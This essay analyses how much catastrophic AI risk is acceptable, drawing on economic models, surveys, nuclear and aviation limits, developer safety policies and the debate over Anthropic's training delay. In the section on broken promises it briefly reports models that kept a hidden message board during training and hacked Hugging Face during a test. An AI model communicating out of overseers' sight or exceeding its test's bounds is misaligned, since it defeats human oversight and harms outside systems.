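In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagines an AI that raises consumption per person by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Society can use the AI for as long as it likes, then stop and keep the gains. Jones made up these figures to show how the trade-off works.

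The best time to stop depends on the risk-aversion coefficient, which sets how quickly extra consumption loses value. With a coefficient of 1 (logarithmic utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's welfare. With a coefficient of 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and with 3, a quarter as much.

Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times average consumption. The ratio between the two rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less use for additional money. In this case, society should stop using the AI when the ratio reaches 10, which is the growth rate divided by the yearly risk.

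| Risk-aversion coefficient | Years of use | Consumption at the end | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

If the yearly risk were 2%, society should stop using AI when the ratio reached 5. The ratio is already 6, so society should never start, whatever the coefficient. With logarithmic utility, doubling the estimated risk changes the best policy from 40 years of use to none. Real estimates of AI risk differ by much more than a factor of two.

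A one-step version, which is an illustration rather than Jones's own calculation, shows where the caution comes from. Suppose people choose only once, and success immediately multiplies their consumption by 50. If *d* is the chance that everyone dies, and death has a utility of zero, they should accept the gamble when:

(1 − *d*) × *u*(after) ≥ *u*(now)

The largest acceptable risk is therefore 1 − *u*(now)/*u*(after). As in Jones's model, consumption today is 1 and utility today is 6.

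| Coefficient | Utility of consumption *c* | Utility after a fifty-fold gain | Largest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 + ln *c* | 9.91 | 39% |
| 2 | 7 − 1/*c* | 6.98 | 14% |
| 3 | 6.5 − 1/(2*c*²) | 6.50 | 8% |

With a coefficient of 2, a life is now worth 6 in utility and can never be worth more than 7. People would be risking 6 to gain at most 1, so even unlimited wealth would raise the highest risk they would accept only from 14.0% to 14.3%.

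Hana and Ivan both put the chance of extinction at 10% and expect the same fifty-fold gain, but Hana's coefficient of risk aversion is 1 and Ivan's is 3. Hana should therefore accept the gamble and Ivan should refuse it, and neither is making a mistake.

In Jones's fuller model, which has a one-time risk, the limits for coefficients of 2 and 3 are only 4.9% and 1.9%. They are lower mainly because the economy in that model grows by 2% a year without AI, so people who refuse the gamble still become rich, only later. Without that growth, his formula would give about 12% instead of 4.9%. The acceptable risk depends heavily on what the gamble is compared with, as in the dispute over open-weight models.

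The starting ratio of six is also less certain than it looks. Jones bases it on a value of about $10 million per life, and economists usually infer such values from what people will pay to avoid very small risks, such as $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death. Someone might demand proportionally much more to accept a 10% chance of death.

The people in Jones's model also treat a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a random tenth of the population, because each person has the same chance of dying either way. He notes that many people would disagree, which could justify lower limits on risk.

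### Trading it for longer life

AI might also cure diseases. Jones considers an AI that halves the yearly risk of death from other causes to 0.5%, which would raise life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The table shows the largest one-time risk of extinction worth taking in his fuller model.

| Coefficient | 10% growth | 10% growth and halved mortality | Unlimited wealth | Unlimited wealth and halved mortality |
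|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

For anyone with a coefficient of 2 or 3, halving mortality justifies far more risk than unlimited wealth does. Extra consumption soon loses its value, but in this model an extra year of life is worth as much as any other year, apart from a discount for coming later. Two people with the same attitude to money could therefore disagree about AI if only one of them expects it to produce major medical advances.

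In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom applies similar reasoning to people now alive. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that AI far more capable than humans could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would raise life expectancy to about 1,400 years. If *d* is the probability that launching such an AI immediately kills everyone, the launch would increase average life expectancy when (1 − *d*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any *d* below 97%. If AI added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

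Bostrom compares the launch to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. The 97% figure means only that average life expectancy would rise, not that society should accept such a risk. He points out that few people would flip a coin to either double their remaining life or die at once, so he also tries models in which later years count for less. But the coefficient he uses for this, taken from health economics, is only 0.26, which would lower the limit in the simple case from 97% to about 93%. The limit is so high mostly because he assumes people would gain 1,400 years of life, which nobody can check.

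Some critics reject this kind of calculation. Haggstrom, who is 58, writes in *Full speed ahead* that he might die in an AI catastrophe before he reaches 65. He reads Bostrom as mostly in favour of rushing, and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. In an online discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, a critic objected that the paper's calculation assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems. A reply defended the calculation as one component of a wider moral view. That defence is reasonable, but it means the calculation alone can't set a limit on acceptable risk.

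### What Australians said they would accept

Models can show what follows from a given attitude to risk, but researchers have to ask people which attitude they hold. In late 2025 the University of Queensland surveyed 933 Australians. The psychologist Michael Noetel summarized the results in an article. According to Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*:

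- 94% expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation.
- 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to reduce the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would support even a 50-year delay.
- Half would refuse a 1% risk of catastrophe even if AI solved climate change and extended lives by 20 years.

The people who refused were far more cautious than a simple calculation of life expectancy would suggest. On Bostrom's assumptions, 20 extra years would justify a 33% risk of death, even without solving the climate problem. Some people may have refused because they care about their children or humanity's future, because they think extra years of old age are worth little, or because they doubted that AI would deliver the benefits. The survey doesn't show how common each reason was.

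The support for a ten-year delay also conflicts with many of Bostrom's results, in which the best delay is usually less than ten years. But the models behind those results exaggerate the risk of dying during a delay. They give everyone the same yearly risk of death, which has to be 1 in 40 to produce an average of 40 more years. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day works out to only about 1 in 130 people each year. This rate is lower because most people are not yet old.

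At the actual death rate, about 7.8% of people would die during a ten-year delay. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, reducing its chance from 5% to 0.5% would save 4.5% of people on average. Counting only these lives, the delay would be worthwhile unless AI could prevent more than about 58% of the ordinary deaths during those ten years. Many new treatments would still need clinical trials and factories, so the Australians who chose delay could be right even if they cared only about people alive now.

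### Is AI 4,000 times riskier than flying?

Noetel contrasts the 94% who expect aviation-level safety with forecasts that make AI "at least 4,000 times" riskier than flying. He gives the risk of death on a commercial flight as 1 in 30 million, and the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 as between 2% and 12%. Dividing 2% by 1 in 30 million gives 600,000, so he did not get 4,000 by simply dividing one risk by the other. That would have been a mistake, because a flight lasts hours and the forecasts cover 75 years.

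He seems to have compared expected deaths per year, using about 150 for aviation. His article doesn't show the calculation, so the table reconstructs a plausible version from the 2022 forecasting tournament. It uses the median estimates for extinction and treats the rest of the 2% and 12% as disasters that each kill a tenth of the world's 8 billion people.

| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
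| Chance of extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| Chance of a smaller catastrophe | 1.62% | 9% |
| Expected deaths over 75 years | 43 million | 312 million |
| Expected deaths per year | 580,000 | 4.2 million |
| Compared with aviation | 3,900 times | 28,000 times |

These results are close to the 4,000 and 30,000 that Noetel reports, so his comparison probably uses the same period for both risks. But it still treats two very different kinds of number alike. The 150 aviation deaths come from accident records, while the AI deaths are an average over many possible futures in which nobody dies and a few in which almost everybody does. That average is as uncertain as the forecasts used to calculate it. A quarter of the superforecasters put the chance of extinction close to zero, and using their estimates would make the ratio much smaller.

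Noetel also asks readers to imagine five Dreamliners crashing every day, and calls this the level of risk Australians currently face. The comparison fits the yearly average, but people could count the deaths from daily crashes and learn from them, while a single catastrophe would give no such warning.

### Questions about very small chances

It is unclear what level of risk people have in mind when they ask for aviation-level safety. Most know that flying is very safe, but few could say whether the chance of dying on a flight is one in 100,000 or one in 30 million. The 94% figure shows that people want AI to be very safe, but a regulator can't derive a numerical risk limit from it.

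The question about a 1% risk also fails to distinguish between people with very different limits. Someone who would accept at most one chance in 1,000 and someone who would accept at most one in a billion would both refuse 1%, although their limits differ by a factor of a million. Researchers could instead offer the same benefits at 1%, then 0.1%, then 0.01%, and so on until the respondent accepts. Chan and Kurtis use a similar sequence for improvements in AI judges and weapons.

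Answer formats can also hide small probabilities. In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), respondents used a slider that moved in steps of 1% to estimate the chance of AI causing extinction within a decade or two. A person who thought the chance was one in 10,000 had to choose between 0% and 1%, which is 100 times their estimate.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event, choosing from ranges of probability, gave a median estimate between 40% and 60% for the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment. AI researchers who typed their own answers to a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. The paper attributes the gap partly to the format and wording, but also to the kind of people who attend such an event and to two more years of AI progress. Answers about how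 much risk people would accept probably depend on the format too, so a government shouldn't take a legal limit directly from one survey.

### Limits in aviation and nuclear power

Regulators in other industries have set numerical limits on risk, such as aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, by Behrens and Özcan, compares nuclear rules in several countries, and Ziosi and colleagues give the figures British regulators use for the risk of death.

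| Country | What the rule limits | Yearly limit for each reactor or plant |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Damage to the reactor core | 1 in 10,000 |
| United States | A large release of radioactivity | 1 in 1 million |
| France | Reactor failure | 1 in 100,000 |
| Britain | Risk of death | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000; broadly acceptable below 1 in 1 million |

When a risk falls between Britain's two limits, the operator must make it "as low as reasonably practicable". This means adding safety measures until the next one would cost disproportionately more than the risk reduction it brings is worth. A fixed limit ignores benefits and costs, and the British system partly solves this by using a fixed limit only for the worst risks.

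Whether the risk from AI is acceptable depends heavily on which industry's standard is applied. In the reconstruction of Noetel's figures, the superforecasters' estimates give each person about a 1 in 14,000 chance per year of dying in an AI catastrophe. That is thousands of times worse than aviation but falls between the two British nuclear limits, a range in which a regulator might allow the risk if the operator had taken every reasonable precaution. The AI experts' estimates give about 1 in 1,900, which would be unacceptable under both standards. Even the British limits may be too generous for AI, since the worst accident at a nuclear plant could not kill everyone on Earth.

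Each limit also applies to a particular unit, such as a flight hour or a reactor-year. If ten AI developers each kept their yearly chance of causing a global catastrophe below 0.1%, the total could still be almost 1% a year. A public limit on AI would therefore need to cover the whole industry, with some way of dividing the permitted risk among companies.

### Whether AI should have such limits

AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead. For example, a company might promise stronger security once a model can help a novice make a biological weapon. Capability thresholds are easier to test, but Ziosi and colleagues point out that they often leave out factors that affect the danger, such as how many people are trying to carry out attacks. The same model, with the same test scores, could be much riskier in a year when more groups wanted such a weapon.

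A risk threshold avoids this by stating the harm directly. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* gives the example of a rule that AI must not add more than a stated number of percentage points to the chance that cybercriminals cause a certain amount of damage. The paper calls such thresholds more principled but harder to apply, because estimates of AI risk are unreliable. It recommends using them to decide where to set capability thresholds, then relying mainly on those in everyday decisions.

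Experts from the AI, nuclear and aviation industries discussed the same problem at the AI Action Summit. According to the OECD's summary, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, some participants thought that AI was too new, too varied in its uses and too short of accident data for precise limits. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began discussing thresholds for it. This is a fair reply to the claim that a new industry can't have limits, although a neural network has no parts that engineers can test separately.

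When risk estimates are very uncertain, who bears the burden of proof can matter more than where the limit is set. Suppose the limit is 0.01% and experts' estimates for a model range from 0.001% to 1%. A regulator who must prove that the model exceeds the limit can't stop it, while a developer who must prove that it meets the limit can't release it. Behrens and Özcan found that in the nuclear, food, drug and aviation industries, governments usually define acceptable risk and companies must demonstrate that they meet the standard. A government that copied the nuclear industry's numerical limits without putting the burden of proof on companies would leave out much of what makes those limits effective.

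Participants at the summit also warned that numerical thresholds can hide value judgements. No experiment can show that a risk of one in a million is acceptable and two in a million is not, so setting the limit is a value judgement even though the number looks technical. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, found that governments were interested in thresholds but noted that it was still unclear which ones would be appropriate.

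### What AI developers have committed to

In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* assessed 12 developers' safety policies against 65 criteria, mostly based on practice in other dangerous industries. Anthropic scored highest overall, with 34%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept.

Some of the policies describe the harm in detail. OpenAI calls harm severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. The AI company xAI refers to weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism causing more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Meta lists catastrophes it wants to prevent, such as widespread losses from fraud. These descriptions cover what Kaplan and Garrick call consequences, but none of the 12 companies states what likelihood of such harm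 it would accept.

Google DeepMind says its thresholds for AI pursuing the wrong goals are exploratory, so it doesn't set an acceptable level of risk for them. It is at least open about this, but AI pursuing the wrong goals is among the dangers most likely to affect people who never use its products.

The reviewers found no documented process for choosing a risk tolerance, and almost no company sought outside guidance on it. A company that releases a model still accepts some risk on other people's behalf. If the company doesn't say how much, outsiders can only try to infer the level from its safeguards, and they may not notice if the level rises.

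The review has limits. It scored written commitments, so a careful company with a vague policy would do badly. The reviewers' organisation, SaferAI, had also helped the company G42 write its policy, which ranked third. A company could reasonably refuse to give a probability it can't estimate. But it could still say what level it would consider too high, as nuclear regulators did, and explain how confident it was of staying below that level.

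A California law requires large developers to publish their policies and allows fines of up to $1 million for violating them. But if a company promises to keep risk "acceptable" without defining the word, a court has little to enforce.

### When some people gain and others bear the risk

Ziosi and colleagues describe a standard method, called risk-bearing capacity, that estimates how much risk an organisation can take without endangering its own stability or goals. This may suit a company that is risking its own money. But an AI disaster could cause other people losses far greater than everything the company owns, which is the most the company itself can lose.

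People with the same preferences may also have different limits if their incomes differ. Jones notes that poorer people gain more from extra consumption, so they should be more willing to gamble. In the one-step example, suppose three people have a coefficient of 2 and expect AI to multiply their consumption by 50.

| Consumption now | Utility now | Utility after success | Largest acceptable risk |
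|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 3 | 6.92 | 57% |
| $40,000 | 6 | 6.98 | 14% |
| $160,000 | 6.75 | 6.995 | 3.5% |

The poorest person's risk limit is high only if they receive the gains. If AI made only the other two richer, the poorest should accept no risk.

The risk a person will accept also depends on age. If AI added 20 years to everyone's life, a person with 8 years left could accept up to a 71% risk of death based on life expectancy, while a person with 60 years left could accept only 25%. Bostrom acknowledges these conflicts and says that, other things being equal, old, sick and poor people should prefer an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure.

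The people who decide when to launch may not resemble any of these groups. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* suggests that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more. As a result, safety research might sometimes increase the danger. Suppose humanity's limit is 5% and a selfish developer's is 30%. If research reduced the risk from 60% to 25%, the developer would launch instead of waiting, and everyone else would face a 25% risk instead of none.

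### Averages, votes and vetoes

An analyst has several ways to combine the limits of the three people in the table, and they give very different results.

| Rule | Largest risk the group accepts |
|---|---|
| Add up everyone's utility | 25% |
| Hold a majority vote | 14% |
| Require everyone's consent | 3.5% |

Jones adds up utilities, which is equivalent to averaging them. This accounts for how much each person gains or loses, but it can be very bad for people who gain nothing. If the poorest person received none of the benefits, accepting a risk of up to 7% would still raise the sum, because the other two people's gains would outweigh the danger to that person. The method also counts the richest person's death as more than twice as bad as the poorest person's, since their utilities are 6.75 and 3. Many people would reject that, and an analyst could avoid it by giving every life the same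 value.

A vote gives everyone equal influence but ignores how strongly people feel and how much they could lose. In a vote on whether to accept a 10% risk, the two poorer people would outvote the richest, who would then face almost three times the highest risk they would accept. A majority could also impose a risk on a much more exposed minority, such as people who live near a likely target of an attack.

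Consent best protects people who bear a risk. A patient can refuse the surgery in Bostrom's comparison, and a nervous traveller can take a train. But nobody can avoid the risk from a dangerous AI that someone else has launched, so requiring consent from everyone exposed would give each person a veto. If half of Australians refuse a 1% risk, this rule would forbid any AI with a risk near that level. It would probably forbid much safer ones too, because some of the world's 8 billion people would refuse almost any risk.

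A veto also favours the status quo. Bostrom emphasizes that people are in danger even if nobody develops superintelligence, since most will eventually die of diseases that it might cure. A dying patient could ask why a healthy neighbour may veto the launch when the patient can't veto the delay. One answer is that a developer who launches a dangerous AI imposes a new risk on the neighbour, while a government that delays it leaves the patient with an existing disease. People who judge only by outcomes may not accept this distinction, but it is a common reason why doctors ask for consent before operating and not before postponing an operation.

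A government could limit the veto to serious risks, or give it to representatives instead of individuals. For example, a treaty could require every region to agree before anyone launched a system with more than a stated chance of causing a global catastrophe. This would give people in every region some protection, but one region could still block a project that would greatly benefit the others.

Future people can't vote or consent. Bostrom deliberately considers only people who already exist in his paper. Counting future people would usually justify more caution, because extinction would prevent all their lives. In Jones's model, giving more weight to the future reduces the acceptable risk for unlimited wealth from 7.1% to 3.1%, with a coefficient of 2. But if AI also halves mortality, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because future generations would live longer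 too.

The 91% figure is sensitive to small changes in its assumptions. The calculation assumes that the value of the future shrinks by 0.05% a year with AI and by 0.55% a year without it, and the result comes almost entirely from the ratio between these two rates. If both rates are about 1.5 percentage points higher, the limit is 30% again. Jones also gives a simpler example in which the same number of people are born each year and AI doubles their life expectancy. Someone who adds up everyone's welfare without discounting the future would then accept a risk of up to 50%.

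### Asking a citizens' assembly

A citizens' assembly lets a representative group of people hear evidence and discuss it before they answer. This could correct some weaknesses of surveys, because members could ask what a 1% risk means and learn how many people would die while they waited. Tech Policy Press' *Let the public govern AI*, written by an organizer of hundreds of similar exercises called Deliberative Polls, says that deliberation makes people better informed and better able to weigh competing considerations. The article also describes plans for a forum to tell companies what users want from AI agents. It might improve the companies' products, but users are not the only people exposed to the risks.

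OpenAI has already responded to one public exercise, the Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization*. Participants cared more about good governance than about specific risks, and wanted to avoid overreliance on technology that people don't understand. The organisers recommended that developers monitor the effects of their models after release and show that they enforce their acceptable-use rules. These priorities are useful, but a company can't determine from them whether to accept a 0.1% chance of catastrophe.

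An assembly on risk tolerance would need more specific choices. Its members could compare launching an AI now at a 5% risk of catastrophe with launching it in ten years at 0.5%, using estimates of the deaths from the catastrophe and from the delay. They could also decide whether those who gain must compensate those who don't, and whether heavily exposed groups should have a veto. Ziosi and colleagues say that methods for involving affected people remain limited or underused, so organisers would have to test whether different groups given the same evidence set similar limits on risk. An Australian assembly couldn't consent on behalf of people in other countries, who would face the same catastrophe.

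## When a developer's character is evidence about risk

If a citizens' assembly set a limit on risk, someone would still have to predict whether developers would stay below it. A developer's honesty and carefulness are relevant to that prediction. They matter less when outsiders can check what the developer does, and they don't show whether its arguments are right. In late 2026, disputes about Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, included both predictions about the company's conduct and accusations that had little to do with any outcome.

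### What a bad reputation can show

Suppose the head of an AI company argues that governments should test models before release, and a critic replies that he is a liar. If the critic means that the argument is therefore wrong, that is a fallacy, because a liar can give a sound argument and anyone can check its steps without trusting him. But if he asks people to believe something they can't check, such as the result of a secret test, their reason to believe it depends largely on his honesty.

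The critic may instead mean that the developer deserves blame, which is a judgement about the past. A company that lied to a regulator may deserve a fine even if it has since replaced everyone responsible and is no longer dangerous. Blame affects outcomes only indirectly, for example when a fine deters other companies.

Or the critic may be predicting that the company will cheat on the tests. This is a claim about probability, so an outcome analysis can include it directly.

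### How much an audit changes

Suppose a trusted developer breaks a safety rule 10% of the time and a distrusted one 40%. Each breach has a 5% chance of causing serious harm, and an outside audit catches 80% of breaches before they do harm. The last row of the table assumes that the distrusted developer hides half of the breaches the audit would have caught. All the figures are invented.

| | Risk from trusted developer | Risk from distrusted developer | Difference |
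|---|---|---|---|
| No audit | 0.5% | 2% | 1.5 points |
| Audit | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.3 points |
| Audit, with concealment | 0.1% | 1.2% | 1.1 points |

If the audit reduces both developers' risk by the same proportion, the distrusted developer is still four times as risky, but the absolute difference is much smaller. The distrusted developer with an audit is also slightly safer than the trusted developer without one (0.4% against 0.5%). A government that audited only the developers it distrusted would therefore leave the larger risk unaudited.

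If developers conceal information, much of this is lost, and the distrusted developer is 12 times as risky as the trusted one. An audit is a good substitute for trust only if the auditors don't rely on the developer for their information. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes placing independent evaluators inside every leading AI company, with roughly the access employees have, and writes that Anthropic has begun working with some.

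Access may not be enough. After Amodei first suggested such evaluators in September, Karpf (2026) objected in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* to his comparison with bank regulators, arguing that they have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. In the table, a breach counts as caught only if it can be stopped, so it isn't enough for an evaluator to find one.

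Amodei has since proposed letting the government block dangerous releases and training runs. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects many problems with this power, but still prefers it to trusting companies to weigh the risks and benefits of their own activities for the public.

### Pressures on good and bad people alike

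Competition pushes every developer in the same direction, which is one reason to look past character. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies warned that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who gave up his equity to leave Anthropic, said in an interview, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners" (Mills, 2026, *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*).

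Amodei (2026) also warned, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that commercial incentives could spur a race to the bottom. Karpf welcomes the admission but thinks Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest can't be aligned. Karpf points out that Amodei was not concerned enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing.

A developer's good opinion of itself can be a reason to keep racing. A commenter on LessWrong imagined a developer that thinks AI has an 80% chance of going well if it builds the technology quickly, and 60% if a rival does. On those figures, the developer would make a good outcome less likely by stopping while its rival continued. But the 20-point difference depends heavily on the developer's view of its own competence and judgement. If three companies each thought they were the safest, at least two would be wrong, but all three would keep going.

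A leader's character is also an imperfect guide to what a company will do. *AI's rebellion phase* (Fried and Mills, 2026) describes a small group of elite researchers who were challenging executives and shaping policy inside OpenAI and other companies. Leaders can also leave, and a law that relied on one chief executive's good judgement would still apply to their successor.

Rules that cover every developer can't assume all of them are trustworthy. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose an agreement led by the United States and China to halt dangerous AI development. They make verification a key part of it because the parties don't trust each other. If it worked, neither government would need to believe the other was trustworthy.

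### What a broken promise predicts

Until such checks exist, outsiders often have little evidence of risk besides a developer's record. Suppose they think a new company is equally likely to resemble the trusted developer in the example or the distrusted one, and then learn that it has broken a safety rule. The probability that it resembles the distrusted one rises from 50% to 80%, and the estimated risk of harm without an audit rises from 1.25% to 1.7%.

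If the company had kept the rule, the risk would have fallen only to 1.1%, because even the distrusted developer keeps the rule most of the time. After one breach, the company would have to keep the rule four times in a row before outsiders again thought it more likely to resemble the trusted developer than the distrusted one. People who give a broken commitment more weight than a kept one may therefore be reasoning well.

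Breaches can also be evidence of carelessness. *The Pacing of the Frontier* describes how OpenAI discovered that its models had shared what amounted to a message board for months during training. The company found out only after its models hacked Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. Many people became more alarmed, partly because of what they learned about supervision and safety culture at the leading companies. Since a careless developer can break as many rules as a dishonest one, they didn't have to believe that anyone had lied to be alarmed.

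Amodei argues that the chance of an AI disaster depends heavily on the choices of developers and of the societies that govern them, and isn't fixed like the odds of a dice roll. If he is right, that is a further reason to care a great deal about the character of the people making those choices. He also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds Anthropic's record mixed. He thinks the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, sometimes fails to do it, and sometimes has no real choice, for reasons that aren't obvious. Actions it was forced to take are poor evidence of good character, because a less scrupulous company would have taken them too.

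Amodei also believes a responsible company can improve its rivals' behaviour. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them. He reports that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes this but suspects some candidates praise a practice mainly to fit in. He also thinks Anthropic's influence on its rivals is partly dangerous, because it encourages them to race towards superintelligence.

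### The six-week training delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of data. Amodei wrote that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision.

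Much of the reaction concerned Amodei's sincerity. When StanislavKrym (2026) posted the announcement on LessWrong as *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one commenter asked whether it was "safety-washing", since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and needed its computers for the next stage anyway. Another replied that someone would blow the whistle on such a trick, and a third doubted that Anthropic would sacrifice people's trust for so small a gain. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2026) had already dismissed Amodei's September call for a slowdown, analysing it partly as "civilized self-deception" in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*.

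A sacrifice is good evidence of sincerity if an insincere company would be unwilling to make it. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, according to a Reuters report relayed in Michael Parekh's newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero* (2026). An insincere company might therefore have been happy to make the same announcement. But investors were also reacting to the rest of Amodei's essay, and a company that delays can still lose some of its lead.

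The AI Futures Project asked instead what the delay would achieve. Its model also covers a waiting period, during which a company may not use a new frontier model to improve later ones. Anthropic will experiment with a 14-day wait, while Amodei recommends that the law require 60 to 90 days.

| Measure | What it postpones | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
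| 14-day wait, kept up throughout AI's rapid improvement | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 day wait, under the same condition | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |

The pretraining delay has a small effect because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks 2–3 days is a slight underestimate, and describes the estimates for the longer waiting period as highly uncertain. Even so, the expected gain depends little on whether the delay is sincere. If a sincere delay gains 2.5 days, someone who is 90% sure that it is sincere should expect a gain of 2.25 days, and someone who is only 30% sure should expect 0.75, a difference of a day and a half. The length of the legal waiting period could matter far more.

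The estimate covers only when dangerous capabilities arrive. Amodei said his purpose was to improve security and alignment. Six weeks of work on these could be worth much more than a few days if it prevented someone from stealing the model. Evaluators inside the company could report whether that work took place, which would be more useful than arguing further about his motives.

Character matters more for the other commitments. The 14-day wait will gain weeks only if Anthropic sticks to it while rivals catch up. Amodei also promises that the company would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. An auditor can check whether a training run has started, but not easily whether executives have reached a conclusion they would rather avoid. Outsiders have to judge that promise largely by how honest they think the executives are, including with themselves.

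Sincere people can also be wrong about the facts. Lifland commends Amodei for publishing his views, but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement. Amodei's essay seems to imply that slowing down within the United States might be enough. They would still disagree about this even if everyone were certain that Amodei was honest.

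### Whether to hand decisions to AI

A few days earlier, AI leaders had argued about whether humanity should hand authority to superintelligent AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will do so, and in many cases should. Critics called this a slippery slope to forfeiting free will. Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and Axios stood by its report.

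The dispute contains several kinds of claim, only some of which concern outcomes.

| Claim | Does it concern an outcome? |
|---|---|
| AI will make some life-critical decisions better than people do | Yes. Trials and accident records can test it for each task. |
| Handing over some decisions will lead people to lose control of the rest | Yes, although no past record gives its probability. |
| Anthropic's rivals praise human control but build the same kind of product | Partly. Anyone can compare the products, and the result may affect how much control people keep. |
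| Some Anthropic employees favour handing over authority | Indirectly. It may help predict what the company will build. |
| Society should never give up self-determination for efficiency or security | No. It is a principle about what to protect. |

Supporters of handing decisions to AI point to self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive much less once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers. This works well for driving because researchers can compare accidents over millions of journeys and regulators can withdraw a bad system. The same method gives much less support to automated government, because nobody can let AI govern thousands of societies and count the failures, and people might be unable to take power back after a mistake.

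In *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Castro (2026) reports that Amodei makes a similar distinction between letting AI govern society and letting it complete a task, such as designing a cancer drug. But each handover might pass its own safety test while people gradually lost the ability to supervise the whole, much as small increases in marginal risk can add up. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro also quotes, fears that people will no longer understand finance, politics or science. AI developers have already handed over a lot of their own work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) reports that Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code in September.

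The Straits Times also noted that Amodei's denial did not address his earlier remarks. Some of them fit his distinction, such as his comment in February that society would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. A 2024 essay fits it less well, because he described an economy in which AI systems would distribute resources according to what they thought made sense to reward in humans, which is close to governing. But he offered this only as a possibility, and he has said that people should stay in charge in many cases even if they make worse decisions. The remarks are weak evidence of a plan to hand over government. Tests of whether Claude accepts human oversight, as Anthropic says it trains the model to do, would be better evidence of what the company is building.

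Amodei also accused rivals of "vibes-based" positioning, complaining that they repeat slogans about human control without changing their products (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Castro observes that Anthropic and OpenAI may disagree less than they appear to, since OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" in terms that resemble Amodei's. If so, a regulator would learn little about the companies' products by comparing how committed their executives sound to human freedom.

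### Criticism of developers' ideology

Other critics judge the ideas that inspired the industry. In 2024 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres published a paper on what they call "TESCREAL", an acronym for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Supporters of these movements variously hope to enhance human beings, settle space, build superhuman AI, reason better, do as much good as possible and protect the distant future.

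*The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) summarizes the paper's reasons for grouping the movements. Gebru and Torres trace them through transhumanism to twentieth-century eugenicists, and argue that discriminatory attitudes and a preoccupation with IQ persist among their members today. They also argue that tens of billions of dollars from wealthy supporters helped drive the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system meant to perform almost any intellectual task. Gebru's institute, DAIR, explains in its own *The TESCREAL Bundle* that, in their view, the resulting systems harm marginalized groups and centralize power, while talk of safety helps companies evade accountability.

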